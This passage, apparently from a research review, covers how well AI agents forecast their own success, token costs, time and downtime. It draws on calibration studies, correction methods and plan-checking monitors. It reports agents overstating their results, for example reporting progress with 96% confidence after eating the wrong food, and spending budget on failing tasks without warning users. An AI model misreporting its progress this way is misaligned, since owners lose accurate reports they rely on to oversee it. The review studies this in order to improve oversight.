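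The owner may also know something the agent does not. Suppose the agent stops because a backup job might lock a table at two in the morning. If it explains this and puts the chance of failure at 15%, the owner can reply that the job no longer runs. Quitting during the switch can also be dangerous, because it might leave some orders on the old server and some on the new one. To choose sensibly between finishing and quitting, the agent has to compare the likely harm from each.

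An agent doesn't always need a probability estimate to decide whether to pause. If it has no account number for a transfer, it should ask for one, however confident it is. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the requirements of the action should trigger a pause, not the model's general sense of confidence, and that an organisation's policy should determine which actions need approval. Whoever writes that policy still has to judge the risks, but they can do so once for a whole class of actions and discuss their judgment openly.

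### Acting on a forecast and showing it

The two views are compatible if the agent uses its forecast to choose an intervention and then shows the forecast to the principal. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) combines fixed rules with a calibrated risk score. Its monitor reads an agent's plan before it runs, including whether each step is irreversible, and then allows the plan, blocks it, sends it back for revision or asks the user to confirm it. The monitor always blocks a plan with two critical rule violations. If there is only one, it blocks the plan when the risk score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user.

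On 128 artificial test plans, the monitor chose the right one of the four responses 37% of the time using the rules alone and 64% of the time with the score added. The score helped the monitor choose what to do about a plan, as we would expect from the forecasters' argument, but did not improve its ability to tell safe plans from unsafe ones.

A pause can also leave a record that people can examine. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a system in which an agent that declines to act must state the type of reason, such as insufficient evidence or a conflict with policy. The system records the decision and passes the case to a person. If an agent abstains too often, its managers can look for missing tools, unclear policies or badly chosen limits on its autonomy. Adding the agent's forecast to the record would let managers see how much risk it had been willing to accept.

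Reversibility is a practical way to decide whether the owner needs to see the odds. If the agent can test a change in a sandbox or easily undo it, it can proceed without asking the owner to read them. When the owner's approval is the only remaining safeguard, the owner needs the odds to decide. The tests in *Calibration Is Not Control* suggested that the agent should give odds for each available option, not just for the action it first proposed.

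For the shop, the agent might write: "I haven't switched to the new server. In the rehearsal, 212 records with accented names came out wrong. If we switch now, there is a 15% chance of losing records. Converting the names first will take 40 minutes and reduce the chance to about 1%." The owner could approve the conversion, or reply that all 212 records are old test data and the switch can go ahead.

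## How often agents succeed when they say they will

The usefulness of a forecast such as "a 15% chance of losing records" depends on how accurate the agent's earlier forecasts were. Researchers have mostly tested the accuracy of agents' forecasts on programming tasks, because hidden tests can show whether the code works. In most of these experiments, agents succeeded much less often than they predicted.

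### Forecasts on a hundred coding tasks

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. Separate copies of the same model estimated the attempt's chance of success at different stages. The first copy saw only the task and the existing code, which it could read but not run. Others made estimates when the attempt was a quarter, half and three-quarters done. Another reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code), and the last reviewed the same patch but was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

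| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

All but one of the averages are too high, and most are far too high. The errors in individual forecasts were also mainly overestimates. Of the forecasts for attempts that failed, 62% had put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of the forecasts for attempts that succeeded had put it below 30%.

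Gaps of this size can reverse a decision. Take a job that earns an owner $10,000 if it succeeds and loses them $10,000 if it fails. On average, it gains $4,600 at a 73% chance of success but loses $3,000 at 35%.

The owner would have done better using each model's success rate instead of its forecasts. Forecasting GPT's 35% success rate for every task gives a Brier score of 0.35 × 0.65, or 0.23 (lower is better). GPT's forecasts scored 0.33 before the work, 0.40 after it and 0.31 when it looked for bugs. The success rate also scores better than the forecasts for the other two models, but an owner can only use it if someone has already measured it.

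The forecasts were also poor at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. Before the work, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude, where 0.5 is chance. After the work, it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. Oddly, reviewers who had seen the patch did slightly worse than forecasters who had not, but with only 22 to 35 successes per model, the difference could easily be luck. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75.

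Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes a reviewer more confident that it will work. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the qutebrowser web browser. The forecaster that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent would need the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer that saw the patch estimated 82% because the logic looked sound, but the patch failed.

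Favouritism towards a model's own work does not explain the optimism. In a smaller test of 25 tasks, GPT's average estimate was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, but Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's.

Asking several models did not reliably expose the error. Before the work, the three models agreed on whether an attempt would succeed (with 50% as the dividing line) in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. When told to look for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

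### Looking for bugs or correcting the numbers

The bug-hunting prompt lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 points and sometimes found the flaw. In one task, an agent had to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer found that later code would still leave the identifier out and gave it 25%, and the patch did fail. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary ones.

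For GPT, though, the prompt lowered forecasts almost uniformly, by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that did not. Even after this reduction, the average forecast was 26 points too high.

A statistical correction can use past results to find the right amount to subtract. Platt scaling, one common method, converts a stated probability q into a corrected one with an S-shaped curve. One version of it is

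corrected probability = σ(a × ln(q / (1 − q)) + b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and the analyst chooses a and b to fit earlier forecasts and outcomes. With a = 1 and b = −1.61, a forecast of 73% becomes 35% and one of 90% becomes 64%. If the original forecasts carry little information, the best a is close to zero, and every forecast moves towards the overall success rate.

Kaddour and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error. They sorted forecasts into bands, took the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each band by its number of forecasts. For GPT, the error was 0.42 with ordinary review, 0.30 with the bug-hunting prompt and 0.01 when they applied Platt scaling to the ordinary reviews.

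Despite the 0.01, GPT's corrected forecasts still do a poor job of separating successes from failures. Platt scaling keeps forecasts in the same order when a is positive, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The corrected forecasts must mostly be near 35%, which makes them nearly constant, like those of the agent in the first section that gave every migration 60%. They would stop the owner from approving bad bets but would seldom identify a good one.

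The prompt may help Gemini's and Claude's forecasts separate successes from failures, which rescaling cannot do. It lowered Gemini's forecasts by 18 points for failures and 5 for successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude, though none of these differences was statistically significant. An owner with a record of past results could have the agent look for bugs first and then rescale its forecasts.

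### Sensible decisions from inflated probabilities

The tasks in that study were hard, and agents faced no penalty for wrong forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested easier tasks and penalized failure.

Researchers first asked models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, before the models wrote any code. The prompt warned that failing later would be "a very costly mistake". The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because it could let a model solve a short task before estimating its chance of success. All the models overestimated their success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Anthropic's more capable Claude models were less overconfident than its weaker ones, but the Meta and OpenAI models showed no such trend.

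In the second experiment, each model received nine contract offers in a row, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1, so the break-even chance of success was 50%. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded and how much it had earned so far.

Barkan and colleagues built the sequences from tasks that every model had solved and tasks that every model had failed. Each sequence had nine contracts, and they used each of the 512 (2⁹) possible arrangements of solvable and unsolvable tasks once, so half of all contracts were winnable. An agent that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, an agent that declined every contract would also earn nothing, and a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract.

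GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more selective and was accepting about half by the fifth contract, which is the right share. Its average forecast fell only slightly and it got no better at ranking tasks. It earned more because it started using the ranking it already had. A good ranking adds nothing to profit when a model accepts every contract, but a model that accepts only the half it ranks highest earns 15 cents per contract offered if 65% of those succeed.

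Several other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more. But every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract, even though half the contracts were unwinnable and the prompt included an instruction to learn from failures.

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether the models' decisions made sense given their own forecasts. For each level of earnings so far, they looked for a forecast probability above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, but the forecast probabilities were too high.

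The researchers also calculated how much each model seemed to value money. At the cut-off c, a rational model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so if u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars,

c × u(w + 1) + (1 − c) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

The models kept to their cut-offs, which is useful evidence that they act rationally. The reported u also rises with wealth for every model, as it should for a rational agent, but this adds little evidence because the equation gives a rising u for any cut-offs between 0% and 100%.

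The cut-offs were generally above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. Alternatively, a model may treat its own stated figures as inflated. If it gives a figure of 80% but would bet as though the chance were 50%, an 80% cut-off is right for a risk-neutral contractor. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but if the second is correct, an owner who takes the figures at face value will approve actions the model itself would have declined.

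### Whether confidence rises or falls during the work

As in the rehearsal example, new evidence should change a calibrated agent's individual forecasts but not their average. Both studies found that the average changed, and for Claude models it rose in one study and fell in the other.

Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and asked them after every tool call to forecast whether they would succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC, a measure of how well forecasts separate successes from failures. Then they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail, and their AUROC fell below where it had started. Models with hidden reasoning did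 no better than those without it.

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, forecasts of success fell during the work in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's. But they fell almost equally in attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, with the two averages never more than five points apart. Stopping the agent whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have stopped attempts that went on to succeed as well as those that failed.

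The two set-ups differ in several ways that could explain this. In Barkan's experiment, the agent doing the work made the forecasts, and each prompt included how many tool calls it had used out of a generous budget of 70. In Kaddour's, a separate copy of the model made them after reading a partial record of another agent's attempt, and its prompt included a question about signs of confusion. Kaddour's study also used harder tasks and a newer Claude model.

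Claude's average forecast of success rose from 17% at the three-quarter mark to 61% for the finished patch, although the actual success rate was 27% throughout. A model reading half-finished work may lower its forecast because the work is unfinished. This is a guess, because neither study varied these factors one at a time.

Forecasts made partway through a task can also be uninformative because the plan changes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. AUROC for stated confidence was about 0.60 at that point and rose to 0.85 at the very end.

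On one set of questions, 87% of searches included at least one explicit change of direction. In an example about a headmaster who became an ambassador, the model's early confidence figures of 55% to 70% were for lines of search it soon dropped. Its confidence was a poor guide to its eventual answer until it found the right person.

A migration probably resembles programming more than web search, because its early steps change things and limit what the agent can do later. Li and colleagues tested this idea on command-line tasks, where agents create files and alter systems. Halfway through the tasks, three models' forecasts of success had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78. A later forecast can still help the owner if the agent gives it before the switch to the new server.

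A high AUROC during a task can also simply reflect how long the run has lasted. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79 to 0.86 in three simulated environments. Long runs tend to fail, so an owner could get much of this information from a step counter. A stricter test compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step. Even after reinforcement learning, the model in that study was better at recognising which tasks it would fail than which attempts at the same task would fail.

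### Newer models and other kinds of work

AI companies have since replaced all the models in the two main studies. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model controlled a simulated person in a house and attempted 100 tasks, from waving to chores with several parts. In about half the runs, the simulator interfered, for example by making the person drop a mop.

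Before starting, the models generally forecast that they would meet almost all of a task's requirements. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but at the end they still overestimated what they had achieved. Some of the early overestimation is understandable, because accidents such as a dropped mop could not be foreseen. The final overestimation is harder to justify, because by then the models had the full history of the task.

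Part of the problem was that models misjudged what had just happened. One ate an eggplant when the task was to eat bread, and reported progress with 96% confidence. Such mistakes also affected the models' forecasts. When a model wrongly reported progress and also revised its forecast, it raised its expected completion by 31 points on average, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points.

Yang and colleagues found that confidence before starting had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 in Kaddour's study. The household tasks ranged from trivial to difficult, which makes them easier to rank, and the models rated the chance that their list of completed requirements would be exactly right, not the chance of success. The higher AUROC therefore doesn't show that newer models are better at predicting their own success. A correction of the same form as the Platt formula above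 reduced calibration error for all eight models, even on tasks not used to fit it.

Some recent models overestimate how well they did on a task, but at least one usually underestimates it. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt programs from their compiled versions and then estimated their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol estimated scores in the mid-90s for some runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points.

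Opus 5 may just have been better at the work. Its overall accuracy was 96.8%, so it had almost no room to overestimate. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 passed 65% and 61% of the tests on average, but often predicted about 80%. An agent that always predicts 80% will look overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. In one case where both Sol and Opus 5 did badly, each predicted about 70%, but they scored 7% and 14.5%.

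The owner can't subtract the 38-point gap in Kaddour's study from a forecast about a routine migration, because SWE-bench Pro is a collection of problems that leading models usually failed. If the agent completes 97% of ordinary migrations, the same habits could make its forecasts too low. The owner has to base the correction on results from the same kind of task and the model that will do the work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also tested the stronger GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but only on judging and controlling how long they worked.

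There is less evidence from outside programming. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent reviewed a data analysis and estimated how often a slightly different but reasonable analysis would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a rank correlation with the true frequency of 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when there was no real effect. Most of the estimates fell between 30% and 70%, so they were too vague rather than overconfident.

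In all these experiments, agents forecast success, scores or the stability of a conclusion, but never how much damage a failure might do. The benchmark failures themselves were harmless, such as a patch that didn't pass its tests. An agent that overstates its chance of success might understate the chance of losing two million records by the same proportion, by much more, or not at all. Errors in an agent's success forecasts are a reason to distrust its harm forecasts, but the owner can't use them to work out how to correct those harm forecasts.

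### Why forecasts of world events are better

AI systems forecast elections, prices and other public events much better than these results might suggest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots in a Metaculus tournament. The professionals' team led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

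Individual professionals still took the top four places on the summer leaderboard. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a separate benchmark, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

These comparisons measure something different from the coding studies, because a bot can match professionals without being calibrated. Barkan and colleagues had no human forecasts for their coding tasks, so people might have found those tasks just as hard to predict. The tournament result also comes from combining only the ten best bots. When Wilson combined all 274, their forecast trailed the professionals by 12 points. The top-ten result may therefore not apply to an owner who asks one agent for one figure.

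Some overconfidence also remains in event forecasting. *FutureSim* (2026) tests forecasting agents by replaying past news. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, but it gave a probability of at least 50% to 27% of its wrong final answers, and at least 75% to 9% of them. These shares are hard to interpret on their own, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on a quarter of the answers to which it gives 75%.

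A likely reason for the contrast is that the same misunderstanding can cause an agent's work to fail and its forecast about that work to be wrong. The reviewer that gave the library-catalogue patch 85% had overlooked the same piece of code as the agent that wrote the patch. But a bot's misunderstanding of an election does not affect who wins. Event forecasters can also draw on polls, market prices and the frequency of similar events, whereas the agents in Kaddour's study had no record of how often their model had succeeded on such tasks.

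The shop owner can supply that record by telling the agent, "You have attempted 40 migrations like this one, and 36 succeeded." This gives the agent a starting point that doesn't depend on how good its plan looks. It may not be enough, since some models in Barkan's experiment saw their own failures and hardly changed their forecasts. In that case, the owner can use the record to adjust the agent's figure, as the Platt correction does.

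## How often outcomes fall inside the ranges agents state

An agent that overestimates its chance of success might still give sound ranges for quantities, such as how long the shop will be offline. In the most direct test, Ouyang and colleagues asked agents before each task for a 90% interval for the number of tokens they would use. Only 52.7% of the results fell inside these intervals, compared with 82.0% for intervals from TokenCast, a separate statistical model.

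### Ranges for token use

The researchers recorded 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six language models, ranging from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to the small Llama 3.2 3B. The tasks included repairing software, searching for facts and answering questions about long documents. The agents stated intervals for 48 of these tasks, which they attempted many times. Before starting, an agent could inspect the files with all its tools. It then estimated the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the number of tokens it would use.

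TokenCast learns from finished runs of other tasks, using clues such as the length of the request, rather than asking a language model for an estimate. Ouyang and colleagues then widened its intervals by an amount calculated from a further set of tasks. They didn't correct the agents' intervals this way, so part of TokenCast's advantage comes from the correction. They also repeated the comparison while the tasks were under way.

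| Forecast | Coverage, agents | Coverage, TokenCast | Interval score, agents | Interval score, TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, before starting | 52.7% | 82.0% | 3,334,600 | 1,547,900 |
| Next call to the language model | 73.0% | 89.8% | 638 | 549 |
| Same call, partway through | 75.2% | 92.8% | 732 | 576 |
| Rest of the task, after some calls | 77.0% | 91.2% | 941,600 | 574,300 |

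Each token of a miss adds 20 penalty points to the score, so the average size of the agents' misses can also be calculated. Subtracting the average interval width of 354,300 tokens from their first score leaves 2,980,300 points, or about 149,000 tokens averaged over all runs. Since 47.3% of runs fell outside the stated interval, those runs missed by about 315,000 tokens on average, almost the average width of the interval.

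The agents' central estimates were much better than their ranges. On software problems, GPT-5.4's 50% quantile was off by an average of 152,000 tokens, compared with 144,000 for TokenCast, a statistical model, and 179,000 for a forecaster that always gave the median from past tasks. GPT-5.4 therefore estimated its token use nearly as well as TokenCast did, but it was worse at estimating how far off it might be. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped.

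### Why two runs of one task cost different amounts

An agent's language model usually processes the whole conversation again at every step, and the customer pays for those tokens each time. A 10,000-token log file adds 200,000 tokens to the bill if the agent makes 20 more calls after opening it, but only 50,000 if it makes five. The number of later calls depends on events such as whether a test fails, so a small difference early in a run can lead to a large difference in the bill.

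Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured this variation by running eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. The run that used the most tokens on a problem typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Runs with high token use more often reopened and re-edited the same files, and they were not reliably more successful. Experts' difficulty ratings were also a weak guide to token use. Of the problems that experts thought would take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

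Bai and colleagues also had each agent inspect the code, break the task into stages and predict its token use. The correlation between predicted and actual use was never higher than 0.39. All the models tended to underestimate their use, especially the number of tokens they would read. Their predictions stayed low even when actual use reached millions of tokens, perhaps because they did not account for how often they would reread the same material.

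The predictions could also be expensive. GPT-5.2's predictions cost less than 6% as much as the task, but those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest correlation, cost 32% as much. Predictions from two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task and were still worse than Sonnet 4.5's.

Variation between runs makes a precise estimate impossible, but an agent that knows its token use could double should give a range wide enough to include that. Agents don't seem to learn to do this as they work either. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents at every step for upper and lower bounds on their remaining budget. The agents were consistently too optimistic, and they kept using their budget on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user. More capable agents were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35.

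### What one trial run can add

An owner who can run a task once beforehand can get a much better forecast. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times on five software problems, varying the amount of reasoning and the description of the problem, from a full specification to raw error messages. Smékal trained a simple predictor on four of the problems to learn how these settings affect cost, then used trial runs of the fifth problem at one cheap setting to predict its cost at the other 32 settings.

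| Trial runs | Cost of trial runs | Median error | Multiplier for a budget that holds in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% | not given |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 1.9 |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 1.8 |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 1.7 |

If the predictor estimates a cost of $0.60 after one trial run, the owner should budget $1.14 ($0.60 × 1.9). The correlation between predicted and actual cost was 0.08 without a trial run, 0.39 when agents inspected the code, and 0.72 with a trial run.

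The multiplier is uncertain because Smékal calculated it from the same 160 settings it describes, which came from only five problems and one model. It also applies to the average cost at each setting, so individual runs could exceed the budget more often. The same change can also have very different effects on different problems. Cutting the description to a few sentences raised the cost by 13% on one problem and 115% on another.

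The shop's equivalent is the rehearsal on a copy of the database, which would also show how long the copying takes. A bank transfer can't be rehearsed this way, because a trial run would send the money.

### Requests for higher confidence

A 99% interval should be wider than a 90% interval for the same quantity and contain the answer more often. Epstein and colleagues found that small models of an earlier generation, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, hardly made this distinction. On 500 estimation questions, their 99% intervals contained the answer about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

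To explain this, Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model works from only part of its own distribution each time it answers. Suppose that part contains a share β of the total probability, and that its position varies at random from one answer to the next. A model that then states a 1 − α interval for that part has an actual coverage of

β × (1 − α)

Coverage can therefore never exceed β. If β is 65%, the formula gives 58.5% coverage for a requested 90%, 61.8% for 95% and 64.4% for 99%.

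These figures are fairly close to GPT-4o mini's results, but they are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a model that gave the same interval at every requested level would also produce flat coverage. The hypothesis also has a more distinctive consequence, which the researchers proved mathematically but did not test. If someone asks for a 90% interval many times, the 5% quantile of the lower ends and the 95% quantile of the upper ends should together form a correct 90% interval. This would work only if the model's full distribution is right. If the model has misunderstood the question, every answer could miss on the same side.

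Another experiment suggests that GPT-4o mini was more uncertain than its stated intervals showed. The researchers built new intervals directly from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer, and coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels. On the interval score, where lower is better, the new intervals did worse than the stated ones at the 90% level (33.3 against 27.9) but better at the 99% level (191 against 238).

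Newer models do widen their intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, but not by enough. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions about real quantities, such as the size of the silver shortage in 2025. The models could search older news articles first. No model's 90% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 reached 61.5%. Three models were also asked for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. They gave wider intervals at each higher level, but their coverage fell further short of the target.

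When the request didn't specify a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73% but made no consistent difference to GPT-5.1's. Coverage was lowest for large numbers. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

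### How to correct intervals with past results

An owner with a record of an agent's past forecasts can correct its intervals without knowing why they are too narrow. Epstein and colleagues used one method for this, split conformal prediction. For example, an owner could apply it to the 80% intervals an agent gave for the downtime of nine earlier migrations.

| Migration | Stated interval (minutes) | Actual downtime | Distance outside |
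|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 30 | 26 | −4 |
| 2 | 15 to 25 | 31 | 6 |
| 3 | 30 to 45 | 44 | −1 |
| 4 | 10 to 20 | 18 | −2 |
| 5 | 25 to 40 | 52 | 12 |
| 6 | 20 to 35 | 24 | −4 |
| 7 | 40 to 60 | 63 | 3 |
| 8 | 12 to 22 | 30 | 8 |
| 9 | 35 to 50 | 41 | −6 |

Only five of the nine results fell inside, or 56%. The correction takes four steps.

1. For each past migration, find how far the result fell outside the interval. If it fell inside, use the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
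2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest, which gives −6, −4, −4, −2, −1, 3, 6, 8 and 12.
3. Multiply the desired coverage by one more than the number of past cases, and round up. Here that is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so take the eighth distance, 8 minutes.
4. Move both ends of the new interval outwards by that amount. If the agent says "20 to 35 minutes" for tonight's migration, the owner should read it as 12 to 43.

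The corrected interval has at least an 80% chance of containing the result if tonight's migration is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely. Tonight's distance is then equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. This holds whether or not the distances follow a bell curve, and even if the agent's original intervals are poor, though the corrected ones will then be wide.

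Higher confidence levels need more past cases: at least 9 for a 90% interval, 19 for 95%, 99 for 99% and 199 for 99.5%. With fewer, the number in step 3 is larger than the number of past cases, and only an infinite interval has the guarantee.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all migrations, so the intervals could be too wide for routine jobs and too narrow for risky ones. Adding eight minutes to each end matters much more for a ten-minute job than for a ten-hour one. An owner can reduce this problem by applying the method to the logarithms of the times, which moves the ends of every interval by the same ratio.

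In Epstein's experiment, the correction brought all three models close to the requested coverage. It cut the average interval score from 29 to 22 at the 90% level and from 293 to 119 at the 99% level. Ouyang and colleagues used a similar correction for TokenCast, but its coverage before a task was still only 82%. One possible reason is that they had only about 48 tasks for each correction, and repeated runs of one task tend to resemble each other.

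### When new tasks differ from past ones

The guarantee no longer applies if the nine earlier migrations all involved small databases, or if the developer has since replaced the model behind the agent, because tonight's migration is then not exchangeable with them.

The resulting intervals can be too wide as well as too narrow. *Green SARC* (2026), a study of spending limits for agents, calculated a correction from short conversations and applied it to long ones. The intervals contained the actual outcome 98.8% of the time instead of the intended 90%, so a limit based on them would have blocked work unnecessarily.

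Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the correction after every result, restored coverage to 90.0% in the study. In the standard version, with a 90% target and the study's adjustment rate of 0.02, the method lowers the coverage level for the next range by 0.2 percentage points when an outcome falls inside the current range and raises it by 1.8 when an outcome falls outside, so nine hits balance one miss. This works for an agent that does hundreds of similar jobs and sees each result quickly, but it can't protect against a miss on the first unusual job, which may be the most harmful one.

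Another approach gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) measures resemblance by comparing the meaning of the prompts. On a set of exam questions, this method had better coverage than the ordinary one when the subject changed, but it needs at least a few similar cases in the record.

An agent's own estimate can be a better choice than TokenCast's for a kind of task TokenCast has not learned from. When Ouyang and colleagues tested this, TokenCast's errors were 31% larger than the agents' for the next call and 47% larger for the rest of the task. After TokenCast had learned from 20 tasks of the new kind, its errors were 18% and 15% smaller than the agents', respectively.

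### Time, money and damage

Agents tend to underestimate how many tokens they will use but overestimate how long they will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three recent agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed the agents in separate runs.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
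| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | factor of 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | factor of 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | factor of 3.8 |

The earlier study *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found that models' time estimates before agentic tasks were 5 to 10 times too high. Rereading might explain part of the contrast with token estimates, since an agent that doesn't account for it will underestimate its token use by a lot but its working time by much less. Whatever the cause, an owner can't use a correction for tokens to adjust a forecast of minutes.

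Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents for single numbers, so their study doesn't measure how often outcomes fall inside stated ranges. Their results do suggest how wide those ranges would need to be. If forecasts are typically off by a factor of 2.6 in either direction, a 15-minute forecast becomes a range of about 6 to 39 minutes, and larger errors would still fall outside it. In a preliminary test, letting agents read the documentation or try out the tools did not reliably make their forecasts more accurate, and it made Sol's forecasts longer.

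The evidence on financial outcomes is weaker. Ghosh and Devarakonda report that 81% to 83% of share-price changes fell inside models' 80% intervals, which would be excellent. But most of these figures come from only three forecasts per model, which can only give a coverage of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so they can't be simple percentages of forecasts whose intervals contained the outcome. They also concern share prices, not what an agent's own actions would cost.

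None of these studies asked agents about damage, such as how many records a migration might lose, and neither did the tests of success forecasts.

### Whether a range reveals more than a single estimate

Agents' ranges contain some information that a single estimate does not. In Qin and Andriushchenko's tests, every model tended to give wider ranges, relative to the size of the answer, when its central estimate was further from the truth. An owner with ten planned migrations could therefore rehearse the ones with the widest ranges first.

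But agents overstate their confidence in these ranges, much as they overstate their chances of success. If errors in token forecasts followed a bell curve centred on the agent's estimate, a 90% interval that contained only 52.7% of outcomes would have to be about 2.3 times as wide to contain 90%. Widening the interval in both directions is inefficient if the agent usually underestimates its token use, because it needs a higher upper end and gains almost nothing from a lower bottom end.

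An owner could instead ask the agent for a single estimate and build the range from past errors. If 90% of past downtimes were between 0.8 and 2.5 times the agent's estimate, an estimate of 20 minutes becomes a range of 16 to 50 minutes. The agent's own range is worth requesting only if, after correction, it beats this simple method. That would show that the agent can identify which jobs are more uncertain.

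None of the studies above made that comparison. Ouyang and colleagues did not correct the agents' ranges, and Epstein and colleagues compared corrected ranges only with the originals and with ranges built from the model's internal probabilities. To make the comparison, an owner can ask the agent for the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each migration. After a few dozen migrations, the owner can correct the agent's ranges using the earlier results, build a second set of ranges from the 50% quantiles alone, and check which set has the better interval score on the later migrations.

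## Training agents to forecast their own outcomes

An owner can use past results to rescale the probabilities an agent states. Training might make those probabilities more accurate to begin with, and might also help the agent tell good attempts from bad ones, which rescaling can't do. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely.

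### Why a reward for success alone encourages guessing

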